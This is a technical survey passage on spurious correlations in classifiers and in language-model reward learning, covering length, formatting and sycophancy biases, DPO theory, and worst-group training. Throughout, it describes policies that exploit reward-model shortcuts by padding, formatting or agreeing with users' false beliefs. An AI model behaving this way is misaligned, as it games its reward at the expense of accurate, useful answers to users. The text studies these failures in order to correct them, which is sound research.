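# Using methods against spurious correlations in preference and reward learning

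## Background: shortcuts in classifiers and in reward models

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A model that relies on such a link, often called a shortcut, does well on data resembling its training set and badly when the link no longer holds. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image and text classifiers, and have developed many training methods against it. Language models that learn from human preferences have the same problem. In preference learning, each training example is a comparison that consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response won. Longer, more heavily formatted or more flattering responses tend to win somewhat more often than their quality warrants, and models learn this pattern. Methods built for classifiers may not work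 on comparisons.

### Birds and backgrounds

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each bird is a waterbird (such as a gull or mallard) or a landbird, and each background shows water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The task is to name the type of bird, so the bird is the core feature, which determines the right answer, and the background is the spurious feature.

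Combining the label with the background gives four groups. Their sizes in the training set, as *ExMap* (2024) lists them, are very uneven:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Of the 4,795 images, 4,555 are bias-aligned, meaning the background points to the right answer. The other 240 are bias-conflicting, meaning it points to the wrong one.

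Ordinary training computes a loss for each example, a number that is high when the model is wrong, and adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. A model that used only the background would already be right 95% of the time, and the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect the average. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained this way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The second figure, called worst-group accuracy, is the usual measure in this field. The network had fitted all its training images perfectly, including the rare ones, but little of what it learned from the rare ones carried over to new images.

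Text classifiers fail in the same way. In one task, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are common in the contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote the examples. A language model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on this task scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

The remedies differ mainly in where they intervene, and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts most of them into changes to the data, the model's internal representation and the learning procedure. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for its training data, and retrains a model with extra weight on the examples a first model got wrong. Product-of-experts training trains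 the main model jointly with a deliberately biased one, which the developer then discards. Other methods remove the spurious feature from the network's internal activations, or retrain only the last layer. Still others add or rewrite examples until the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a prompt *x* and two responses, a preferred one *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻. The preference may come from a paid annotator, votes by a website's users, or another language model. In the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a single score *r*(*x*, *y*).

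Nobody tells the reward model what the scores should be. Training relies instead on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which turns two scores into a probability that one response beats the other:

P(*y*⁺ beats *y*⁻) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

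loss = −log σ(margin)

If the two scores are equal, the margin is 0, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13 if it favors the preferred response and raises it to 2.13 if it favors the rejected one. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, so the model learns only from how the two responses differ.

The developer then trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point π₀. In full, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

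average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution: the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales. Solving that relation for the reward gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. Put into the Bradley–Terry loss, this yields

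loss = −log σ( β log[π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

The language model now trains directly on the pairs, and its own probabilities serve as an implicit reward. This reward can also pick up any spurious features in the pairs.

### Length

Response length is the best-documented shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three open preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, with technical questions and answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with dialogues whose better and worse responses a language model was prompted to write. They counted how often the longer response was preferred, trained a reward model on each dataset, and trained a policy against each reward model.

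| Dataset | Longer response wins | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens |

Longer responses win only slightly more often in the data. If the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, the correlation between being longer and winning is only about 0.11. Yet when Singhal and colleagues scored eight responses to the same prompt with the WebGPT reward model, score and length correlated at 0.72. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance of the datasets but the strongest correlation between score and length, so how often the longer response wins does not by itself predict how biased the reward model will be.

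Part of the explanation is which pairs a reward model learns. Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin of every training pair over several rounds of training. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from those pairs. When the model strongly favored one response, it was usually the longer one, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. A minority of easy pairs, in which the longer response was preferred, seems to have shaped how the model scored the rest.

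They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators then compared the resulting policies with the starting model. The length-only policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the real reward models. The simulated annotators may favour length, which would raise both sets of win rates, but this cannot fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only about half the time.

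Developers have since curated their data to reduce length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. They checked how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above a wrong one of ordinary length. An older model did better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer ones, at or near the top of the public rankings, did worse, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. All five had a statistically significant length bias, but its direction varied by model.

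### Formatting and flattery

Bold type and bullet lists behave much like length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the widely used Skywork preference data and found that when only one of the two responses had list-style structure, that response won 65.5% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small amount of data can create such a bias. A reward model trained on a dataset with all list examples removed was neutral, scoring the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs that were otherwise identical. Adding pairs in which the list version always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. For bold type, the same proportion of added pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

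Some of this reflects real preferences, since people do often like a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate real preferences from shortcuts by rewriting responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same, then asking both people and reward models to choose. Averaged over five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) and clearly positively with reward-model preference (+0.36). People and reward models disagreed least on structure, and they disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The human results come from only 100 rewritten pairs per feature, with three judgements per pair.

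Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, is harder to measure because agreement is often correct. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier work had found that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no view, and then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models favored the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a recent one reached 58%.

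### RM-Bench and RewardBench

To compare remedies, researchers need test pairs in which style does not predict correctness. The RewardBench benchmark (2024) is poorly suited to this because many of its pairs set a response from a strong language model against one from a weaker model. A reward model can therefore score well by rewarding the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative with about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the same language model wrote both responses, one correct and one containing an error.

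Each response then comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold). Pairing every version of the winner with every version of the loser gives nine comparisons per prompt. The winner has the richer style (longer or more formatted) in the Easy split, both have the same style in the Normal split, and the loser has the richer style in the Hard split. Easy pairs are therefore bias-aligned and Hard pairs bias-conflicting, so accuracy on Hard is roughly analogous to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

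A reward model that looked only at style would get everything right on Easy, half right on Normal and nothing right on Hard. The leading model in Liu and colleagues' 2024 comparison, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, shows a good deal of that pattern. So does the baseline that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained on Skywork data from the language model Gemma 2 9B:

| Split | Richer style belongs to | Skywork model, 2024 | Gemma baseline, 2026 |
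|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | the winner | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Normal | neither | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| Hard | the loser | 46.6% | 42.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. On the Hard pairs in mathematics the Skywork model scored 28.4%.

Better results than these are possible. Wang and colleagues report that the most robust reward models on RM-Bench were trained on 26 million pairs, which their developers selected from a pool of 40 million. Few groups can build a dataset that large, which is one reason to want a training method that works on the data already at hand. The Hard score also needs to be read alongside the other two, because a reward model that penalizes long answers will gain on Hard and lose on Easy without getting any better at detecting errors. The overcorrected models that Fein and colleagues found suggest that this happens.

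Liu and colleagues provide weak evidence that a better score on RM-Bench leads to a better policy. They found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance on downstream tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but both figures come from just four reward models and neither is statistically significant.

Researchers now use RewardBench 2, a newer version with six subsets, mostly to check that a remedy has not damaged a reward model's general accuracy. It too has surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes an automatic search for features that predict labels, reports that length and formatting dominate the predictive features in the Focus subset, and that length still matters in the Ties subset, which was designed to be neutral. The search examined the benchmark's pairs and not any particular reward model, so it shows that a shortcut is available but not whether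 a given model uses it.

### Three differences from classification

Several researchers have proposed applying the classifier methods to reward models because the problem closely parallels Waterbirds. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat verbosity, tone and sycophancy as instances of the same shortcut learning seen in image classifiers. They also note that labels for the spurious attributes are hard to obtain in preference data. Even where such labels exist, a method could fail because comparisons differ from classification.

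Preference learning trains on pairs of responses, and the loss depends on the difference between their scores. A spurious feature such as length therefore has two values in each training example, unlike the single background of a Waterbirds image. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that for a simple class of policies DPO is equivalent to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. They argue that existing theories of shortcut learning do not extend to this setting because they assume a loss on single examples. Even the four groups in Waterbirds have no immediate counterpart, because a preference label compares two responses.

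Preference labels are also judgements. A bird's species determines whether it is a gull, but which of two answers is better may depend on who was asked and how carefully they read. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained agreed with held-out labels only 61.5% of the time on WebGPT and 70% on Stack. When a model disagrees with such a label, either the model or the annotator may have relied on a shortcut. A method that treats a model's errors as a sign of bias has to handle both cases.

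Finally, a classifier's output is usually the end result, while a reward model's score becomes a target for training a policy. The policy learns to produce responses that score higher, and as Zhang and colleagues note, adding a list is easier than improving the content. A small bias that barely lowers a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs can therefore grow large in the policy's responses.

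## What makes a feature spurious in a comparison

Preference labels are judgements, so a definition of a spurious feature for preference pairs has to refer to what people would choose. The definition matters in practice because removing length or agreeableness from a reward model helps only if that feature was a shortcut.

### The invariance assumption

Moya and colleagues describe each response by a list of numbers φ(*x*, *y*), some measuring core features and the rest spurious ones. A feature counts as spurious if changing it while holding the core features fixed doesn't change people's preferences. They call this the invariance assumption. One could test it for length by padding an answer with words that add nothing and checking whether annotators still make the same choices.

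A correlation in the data cannot replace this experiment. Longer answers may win more often only because careful writers both get things right and write more. In that case, padding an answer would not change people's preferences, and length would be spurious even though it predicts the winner.

Moya and colleagues allow that a spurious feature may influence annotators, which fits awkwardly with the invariance assumption. They call such a feature spurious because it should not determine how the policy behaves after training. Read literally, the assumption is a factual claim about annotators, which the padding experiment could refute. Their qualification turns it into a claim about what the developer wants. The distinction doesn't matter if annotators ignore padding, but if they reward it, length is spurious only in the developer's sense and will affect training quite differently.

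### Only differences enter the loss

The analysis concerns log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to e^(θ·φ(*x*, *y*)). The vector θ holds one weight per feature, and θ·φ is the weighted sum of the features. If training starts from weights θ₀, and *w* = θ − θ₀ is the change that training makes, the DPO loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β *w*·*d* ), where *d* = φ(*x*, *y*⁺) − φ(*x*, *y*⁻)

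With β = 1 and θ₀ = 0, this is also the Bradley–Terry loss of a linear reward model, so the results below apply to both.

Because the comparison depends only on the difference *d*, a property of the prompt alone, such as its topic, its length or the opinion the user states in it, cancels out. It can matter only in combination with a property of the response. For example, one response may agree with the user's opinion more than the other does. Response length also cancels when both responses are equally long, so such a pair gives the model no direct information about length.

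### Two routes to a spurious weight

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which for a single pair is −β(1 − σ(β*w*·*d*))*d*. While margins are small, σ(*z*) is close to ½ + *z*/4, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. Using this approximation and averaging over all pairs gives

average gradient ≈ −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σ*w*

Here μ is the average of *d*, which records how far winners exceed losers on each feature. Σ is the second-moment matrix, whose entries are the averages of products of two feature differences. Its diagonal shows how much each feature varies between the two responses, and its other entries show how far two features vary together. The weights settle where the gradient is zero:

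Σ*w* = (2/β) μ

This is the population optimum, the solution reached with unlimited data, so any spurious weight in it does not come from having too few pairs.

The simplest case has one core feature and one spurious feature, scaled so that the diagonal entries of Σ are 1. If *c* is the off-diagonal entry, which in this scaling serves as the correlation between the two differences, the solution is

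spurious weight = (2/β) · (μ_s − *c* μ_c) / (1 − *c*²)

where μ_c and μ_s are the mean differences of the core and the spurious feature. Moya and colleagues call the contribution of μ_s mean bias and the contribution of *c* μ_c correlation leakage.

Mean bias is easiest to see when *c* is zero. Suppose the length feature is +1 when the winner is longer and −1 when it is shorter. In WebGPT, where longer responses win 55.7% of the time, the feature's mean is 0.557 − 0.443 = 0.114. With β = 1 the weight is 0.23, and σ(0.23) is 0.557. A model whose only input is which response is longer therefore learns to give the longer one a probability of winning equal to its actual win rate.

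If good answers tend to be long, winners will be longer on average even when nobody cares about length. The regression subtracts the part of this difference that quality explains, so leakage enters with a minus sign. The table shows the result for β = 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Mean difference (core, spurious) | Mean bias | Leakage | Spurious weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | +2.22 | −2.22 | 0 | 1 |
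| (0.5, 0.5) | +2.78 | −2.22 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | −2.22 | −2.22 | 2.78 |

Raising the mean spurious difference from 0.4 to 0.5 makes the model weigh both features equally. In the last row, winners are not longer than losers on average, yet the model penalizes length heavily, because at this correlation better answers would be expected to be longer. (The approximation is less reliable for weights this large.) A model can therefore learn a bias against length from a dataset in which length has no average advantage.

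### When the two routes cancel

Moya and colleagues prove that the population optimum generically gives a spurious feature some weight if winners and losers differ on average in that feature, or if it correlates with a core one. "Generically" means that exceptions require an exact coincidence between μ and Σ. The top row of the table is an important example of such a coincidence.

Suppose annotators satisfy the invariance assumption and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, using only the core feature with a weight of 1. They see the two responses in random order, and *D* is the features of response A minus those of response B. Response A wins with probability σ(*D*_c), so the average winner-minus-loser difference is *D*(2σ(*D*_c) − 1), or about *D* × *D*_c/2. Averaging this approximation over pairs gives a core mean of ½ × 1 = 0.5 and a spurious mean of ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, which match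 the top row.

The result holds without the approximation. If the true preference probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula with zero weight on the spurious feature, the true weights predict every probability correctly, so no other weights can have a lower average loss. If Σ is invertible, they are the only optimum. With enough data and training, the learned weight on the spurious feature will therefore approach zero, whether the feature's correlation with quality is 0.8 or 0.99.

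The theorem holds for any μ and Σ. But when annotators judge only by core features and follow the Bradley–Terry model, their choices link μ to Σ so that the "coincidence" always occurs. Correlation alone therefore does not produce a shortcut in the population optimum. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not assume Bradley–Terry annotators, so it allows for several departures from these conditions that do produce a shortcut.

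### What brings the spurious weight back

Biased labels are the most direct departure. If annotators reward both quality and length, with a weight of 0.56 on each, the data have mean differences of (0.5, 0.5), and the model recovers the annotators' weights. In one of Moya and colleagues' linear simulations, the core and spurious features are independent, and the simulated annotators reward both. The learned spurious weight then accurately estimates what the annotators want, and the simulation violates a literal reading of the invariance assumption.

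Unmodelled quality can produce the same numbers even when annotators are unbiased. Suppose annotators care only about true quality, which the model can estimate only through a core feature and a spurious feature. Each feature correlates with true quality at 0.89, with independent errors, so the two correlate with each other at 0.8. If annotators give quality a weight of 1.12, the mean differences are again (0.5, 0.5) and the learned weights again (0.56, 0.56). These statistics alone therefore cannot show whether annotators reward length.

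In the neural-network experiment in Moya and colleagues, a hidden quality variable determines the preferences, and the core features are noisy measurements of it. An additional spurious feature tracks quality with much less noise, so even an ideal predictor would rely on it as long as the correlation held. Trained on ordinary pairs, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious feature agreed with quality than when it conflicted. When the experimenters reversed the correlation, accuracy stayed near 25% even as the number of training pairs increased to 128,000.

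A wrong noise model can have a similar effect. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes a particular relation between the difference in quality and the chance of an error. If annotators err in some other pattern, a spurious feature with a suitable relation to quality can help correct the mismatch. The weight on length, for example, stays at zero whatever the error pattern if the expected difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality, as in jointly normal data, but it may not be zero if length rises with quality only up to a point.

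In the extreme case where annotators never err, the loss has no finite optimum. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its weights lowers the loss further, so what it learns depends on when training stops.

Even with ideal labels, limited training leaves some weight on the spurious feature. At the start all margins are zero and the gradient is proportional to μ, so in the top row of the table the first step changes the core and spurious weights in the ratio 5 to 4. Under the linearized gradient, the spurious weight then rises to a peak of 0.34, when the core weight is 0.58, and declines toward zero. Falling below 0.05 takes about eight times as long as reaching the peak, because the two features correlate at 0.8 and few pairs separate them.

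Moya and colleagues saw this rise and slow decline in a simulation whose annotators rewarded only core features. After 15,000 steps, the spurious weights were still larger than the formula predicted. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. Unfinished training is another plausible cause, because with their step size, number of steps and β, the spurious weight in the two-feature example would still be about 0.20.

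In their language-model experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose the better of two hotels, using a single pass over 5,000 pairs. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined the better hotel, so the labels had no errors. Better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, none of which entered the formula. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs from the same distribution, 74% when the irrelevant attributes were unrelated to quality and 64% when they were associated with worse hotels. The labels contained no bias toward large lobbies, so the model learned a true shortcut, though the experiment does not show that the shortcut would survive much longer training.

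Finally, the two features may never vary separately in the data. In a small reward-learning example, Moya and colleagues used three kinds of pair, and the spurious feature differed between the responses only when one particular core feature differed by the same amount. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent from zero splits the weight equally between them, and adding more pairs of the same kinds does not change the split. The theorem excludes this case because Σ is not invertible. The example still shows why it helps to include pairs that differ only in the spurious feature, which is the idea behind training on ties.

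These causes also determine whether more data would help. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall on new data into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and a part due to the shift, which does not shrink. In the middle row of the table, each feature contributes 0.28 to an average margin of 0.56. If the spurious mean changes from 0.5 to −0.5 in new data, the contributions cancel and the average margin is zero, however precisely training estimated the weights. This applies when the spurious weight comes from biased labels or unmodelled quality. A spurious weight left over from short training will shrink as training continues.

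### Earlier and later experiments

Robotics researchers encountered several of these conditions before the recent work on language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien, He and colleagues learned rewards for simulated control tasks from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Some learned rewards predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly but still produced poor behavior when a policy optimized them. Irrelevant input features, noisy preferences and missing information about the state made this problem worse. The missing information corresponds to unmodelled quality. Because a reward can predict preferences well and still lead to bad behavior, accuracy on held-out pairs is little help in detecting shortcuts.

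In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods to see whether learning from comparisons makes a language model more or less prone to shortcuts than copying good answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the preferred response, DPO trains on both responses in the pair, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single responses marked as good or bad. They built nine datasets with an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples, trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each, and tested them on a broader range of questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models for six of the datasets.

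| Pattern in the training data | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: correct answers all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Math: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: correct answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
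| Documents: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods do better in mathematics and SFT does better on questions about documents. For shortcuts, the change in score between the 10% and 90% settings is more relevant than the score levels, and it favors DPO. SFT lost 12 points on one document dataset and 36 on another, while DPO never lost more than about 3 points in the table.

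DPO's apparent robustness may simply reflect lighter training. SFT ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, and DPO for one pass at 0.000003. DPO's average accuracy on document questions stayed between 28.4% and 31.1% across four quite different patterns and both proportions, as expected if training had barely changed the model. The experiment also measured task accuracy rather than reliance on the planted feature. For both reasons, it does not establish that the comparison loss protects a model from shortcuts.

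### When length is wanted

People asking for a detailed explanation usually want a longer answer than people asking for a date. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing remedies are flawed because they suppress the effect of length regardless of the prompt. They tested two such remedies on WebGPT. One balances the training data so that, within each range of length differences, the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one. The other, ODIN, gives the reward model two output layers, one for quality and one for length, and discards the length score after training.

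Their own method keeps both scores and adds a third output that reads only the prompt:

reward = quality(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*x*) · length(*x*, *y*)

*g*(*x*) remains after the subtraction that removes properties of the prompt alone, because it multiplies a property of the response. Extra loss terms push the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and make the length score track length closely.

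| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures when the shorter response won | Failures on all other pairs | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | −0.02 |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the fourth column "length-sensitive", and failures on them more than doubled under both existing remedies. A pair is "length-sensitive" if the winner was not the shorter response, whether or not the prompt calls for a long answer. These are essentially the bias-aligned pairs, some of which an ordinary model gets right only because it favors length. Any method that removes this shortcut will get some of them wrong. If length were unrelated to how hard a pair is, a model that ignored length completely would fail equally often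 in both columns, and the two existing remedies have fairly similar failure rates in the two.

The 3 to 4 point drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that the two existing remedies removed something useful. But the drop is ambiguous, because the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels. If those annotators reward padding, a model that ignores padding will score worse. The adaptive model was also not consistently more accurate than the ordinary one. When Bu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B or the larger Vicuna-13B, the ordinary reward model was slightly more accurate, though both existing remedies remained worse.

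Bu and colleagues also tested more directly whether length matters in some contexts and not others. They took questions from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and law, lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The correlation between length and human ratings varied by forum, and the adaptive model's sensitivity to length followed that variation more closely than ODIN's did. This supports treating length as spurious for some prompts and as a sign of quality for others, although the correlation could also reflect a bias toward longer responses that is stronger in some forums.

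The invariance assumption can accommodate this if the core feature is whether a response has the detail its prompt calls for, because adding requested detail changes that feature and padding does not. A token count cannot distinguish requested detail from padding, so a method that works on the token count must either lose some accuracy or use the prompt to learn when length is likely to be useful.

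### When annotators prefer flattery

With flattery and agreement, the problem may come from the annotators themselves. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Only pairs with one response of each kind can directly shift the reward of one group relative to the other. For each such pair, they convert the probability *p* that annotators prefer the endorsement to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are positive when *p* exceeds one half. They measure annotator bias by averaging these log-odds over the pairs.

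They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators, an unrestricted reward model trained on unlimited data gives endorsements a higher average reward exactly when this measure is positive. This follows because the Bradley–Terry formula sets the log-odds of preferring one response over another equal to the difference between their rewards. If the formula fits imperfectly, the result still holds if the bias is large enough relative to the model's average error.

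Because the measure averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose annotators prefer the endorsement with probability 60% in nine of ten pairs, and prefer the correction with probability 99% in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute +0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model will favor corrections. Counting how often endorsements win would wrongly predict that the model favors endorsements.

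When the measure is positive, the reward model has learned a pattern that is in its data, so Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution, not a failure of reward modeling. Making a response more agreeable without changing its accuracy changes which response people choose, so agreement is not spurious under a literal reading of the invariance assumption. The developer may still want the reward model to ignore agreement, but the error is in the labels.

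Shortcuts and biased labels call for different remedies. A reward model that overestimates how much annotators like agreement will get some of their labels wrong in identifiable ways, and giving those examples more weight in training can correct the overestimate. If annotators really do prefer agreement, a sycophantic model will predict held-out labels more accurately than a non-sycophantic one, so selecting models by that accuracy will preserve the bias. Correcting this bias requires information from outside the preference pairs, such as verified answers, more careful annotators or an explicit penalty on agreement.

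The evidence is mixed on which problem is more common. Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one scored 64 responses that endorsed the answer and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave endorsements the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This shows that the bias exists, but not whether it came from the annotators. Earlier work they cite found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, which suggests that the labels are biased. The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests the opposite for surface features in general, since people on average slightly disliked additions that reward models favored. Both findings could be right, because flattering someone is a different behavior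 from endorsing a false belief.

An annotator may favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because the annotator shares the user's mistake. If the second explanation is right, reward models should be more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, as happens when a chat service collects votes from its own users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. One could test it by giving the same pairs to independent annotators and comparing their labels with the users' labels.

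## Groups of pairs and worst-group training

If a developer knows that a reward model relies on length, the most direct remedy is to give more weight to training pairs in which the shorter response won. Group DRO sets such weights automatically. It is a standard method for classifiers when the developer knows each training example's group.

### How group DRO works

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is worst off:

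minimize over θ the maximum over *g* of L_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and L_g the average loss on group *g*. In Waterbirds, the developer must know the background of every training image, but not of the images the model sees after training.

The worst group can change from one step to the next, so Sagawa and colleagues do not train on that group alone. They keep a weight q_g for each group, with all weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two updates:

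q_g ← q_g · e^(η L_g), followed by dividing every weight by their sum

θ ← θ − α Σ q_g ∇L_g

The step size η controls how fast the group weights change, and α controls how fast the model's parameters change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.01. The second group's weight is then 2.7 times the first's after 100 steps and 148 times after 500. Because the weights depend on accumulated loss, one unusual batch has little effect. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The extra computation adds less than 5% to training time.

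They tested group DRO on Waterbirds, the sentence-contradiction task and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data for ordinary training and for group DRO.

| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong penalty on large parameters | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 → 76.9 | 21.3 → 84.6 | 6.7 → 86.0 |
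| CelebA | 41.1 → 41.1 | 37.8 → 86.7 | 25.0 → 88.3 |
| Contradiction | 65.7 → 66.4 | not reported | 66.0 → 77.7 |

Under standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but barely on the other two datasets. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so even the worst group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had little left to reduce.

The other two columns show results when a network cannot fit all its training data. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one. Ordinary training then failed to fit many of the rare images, classifying only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

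Accuracy still dropped more on new data for small groups than for large ones. In one Waterbirds model, the drops were 15.4 points and 1.0 point, respectively. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. In a comparison with more extensive tuning, this came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and was further behind on CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On the contradiction task it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Fixed weights can overemphasize a rare group, whereas group DRO lowers a group's weight once its loss falls below that of the others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,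 Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected classifiers more than retraining the last layer did, but required more computation.

### Why weights can lose their effect

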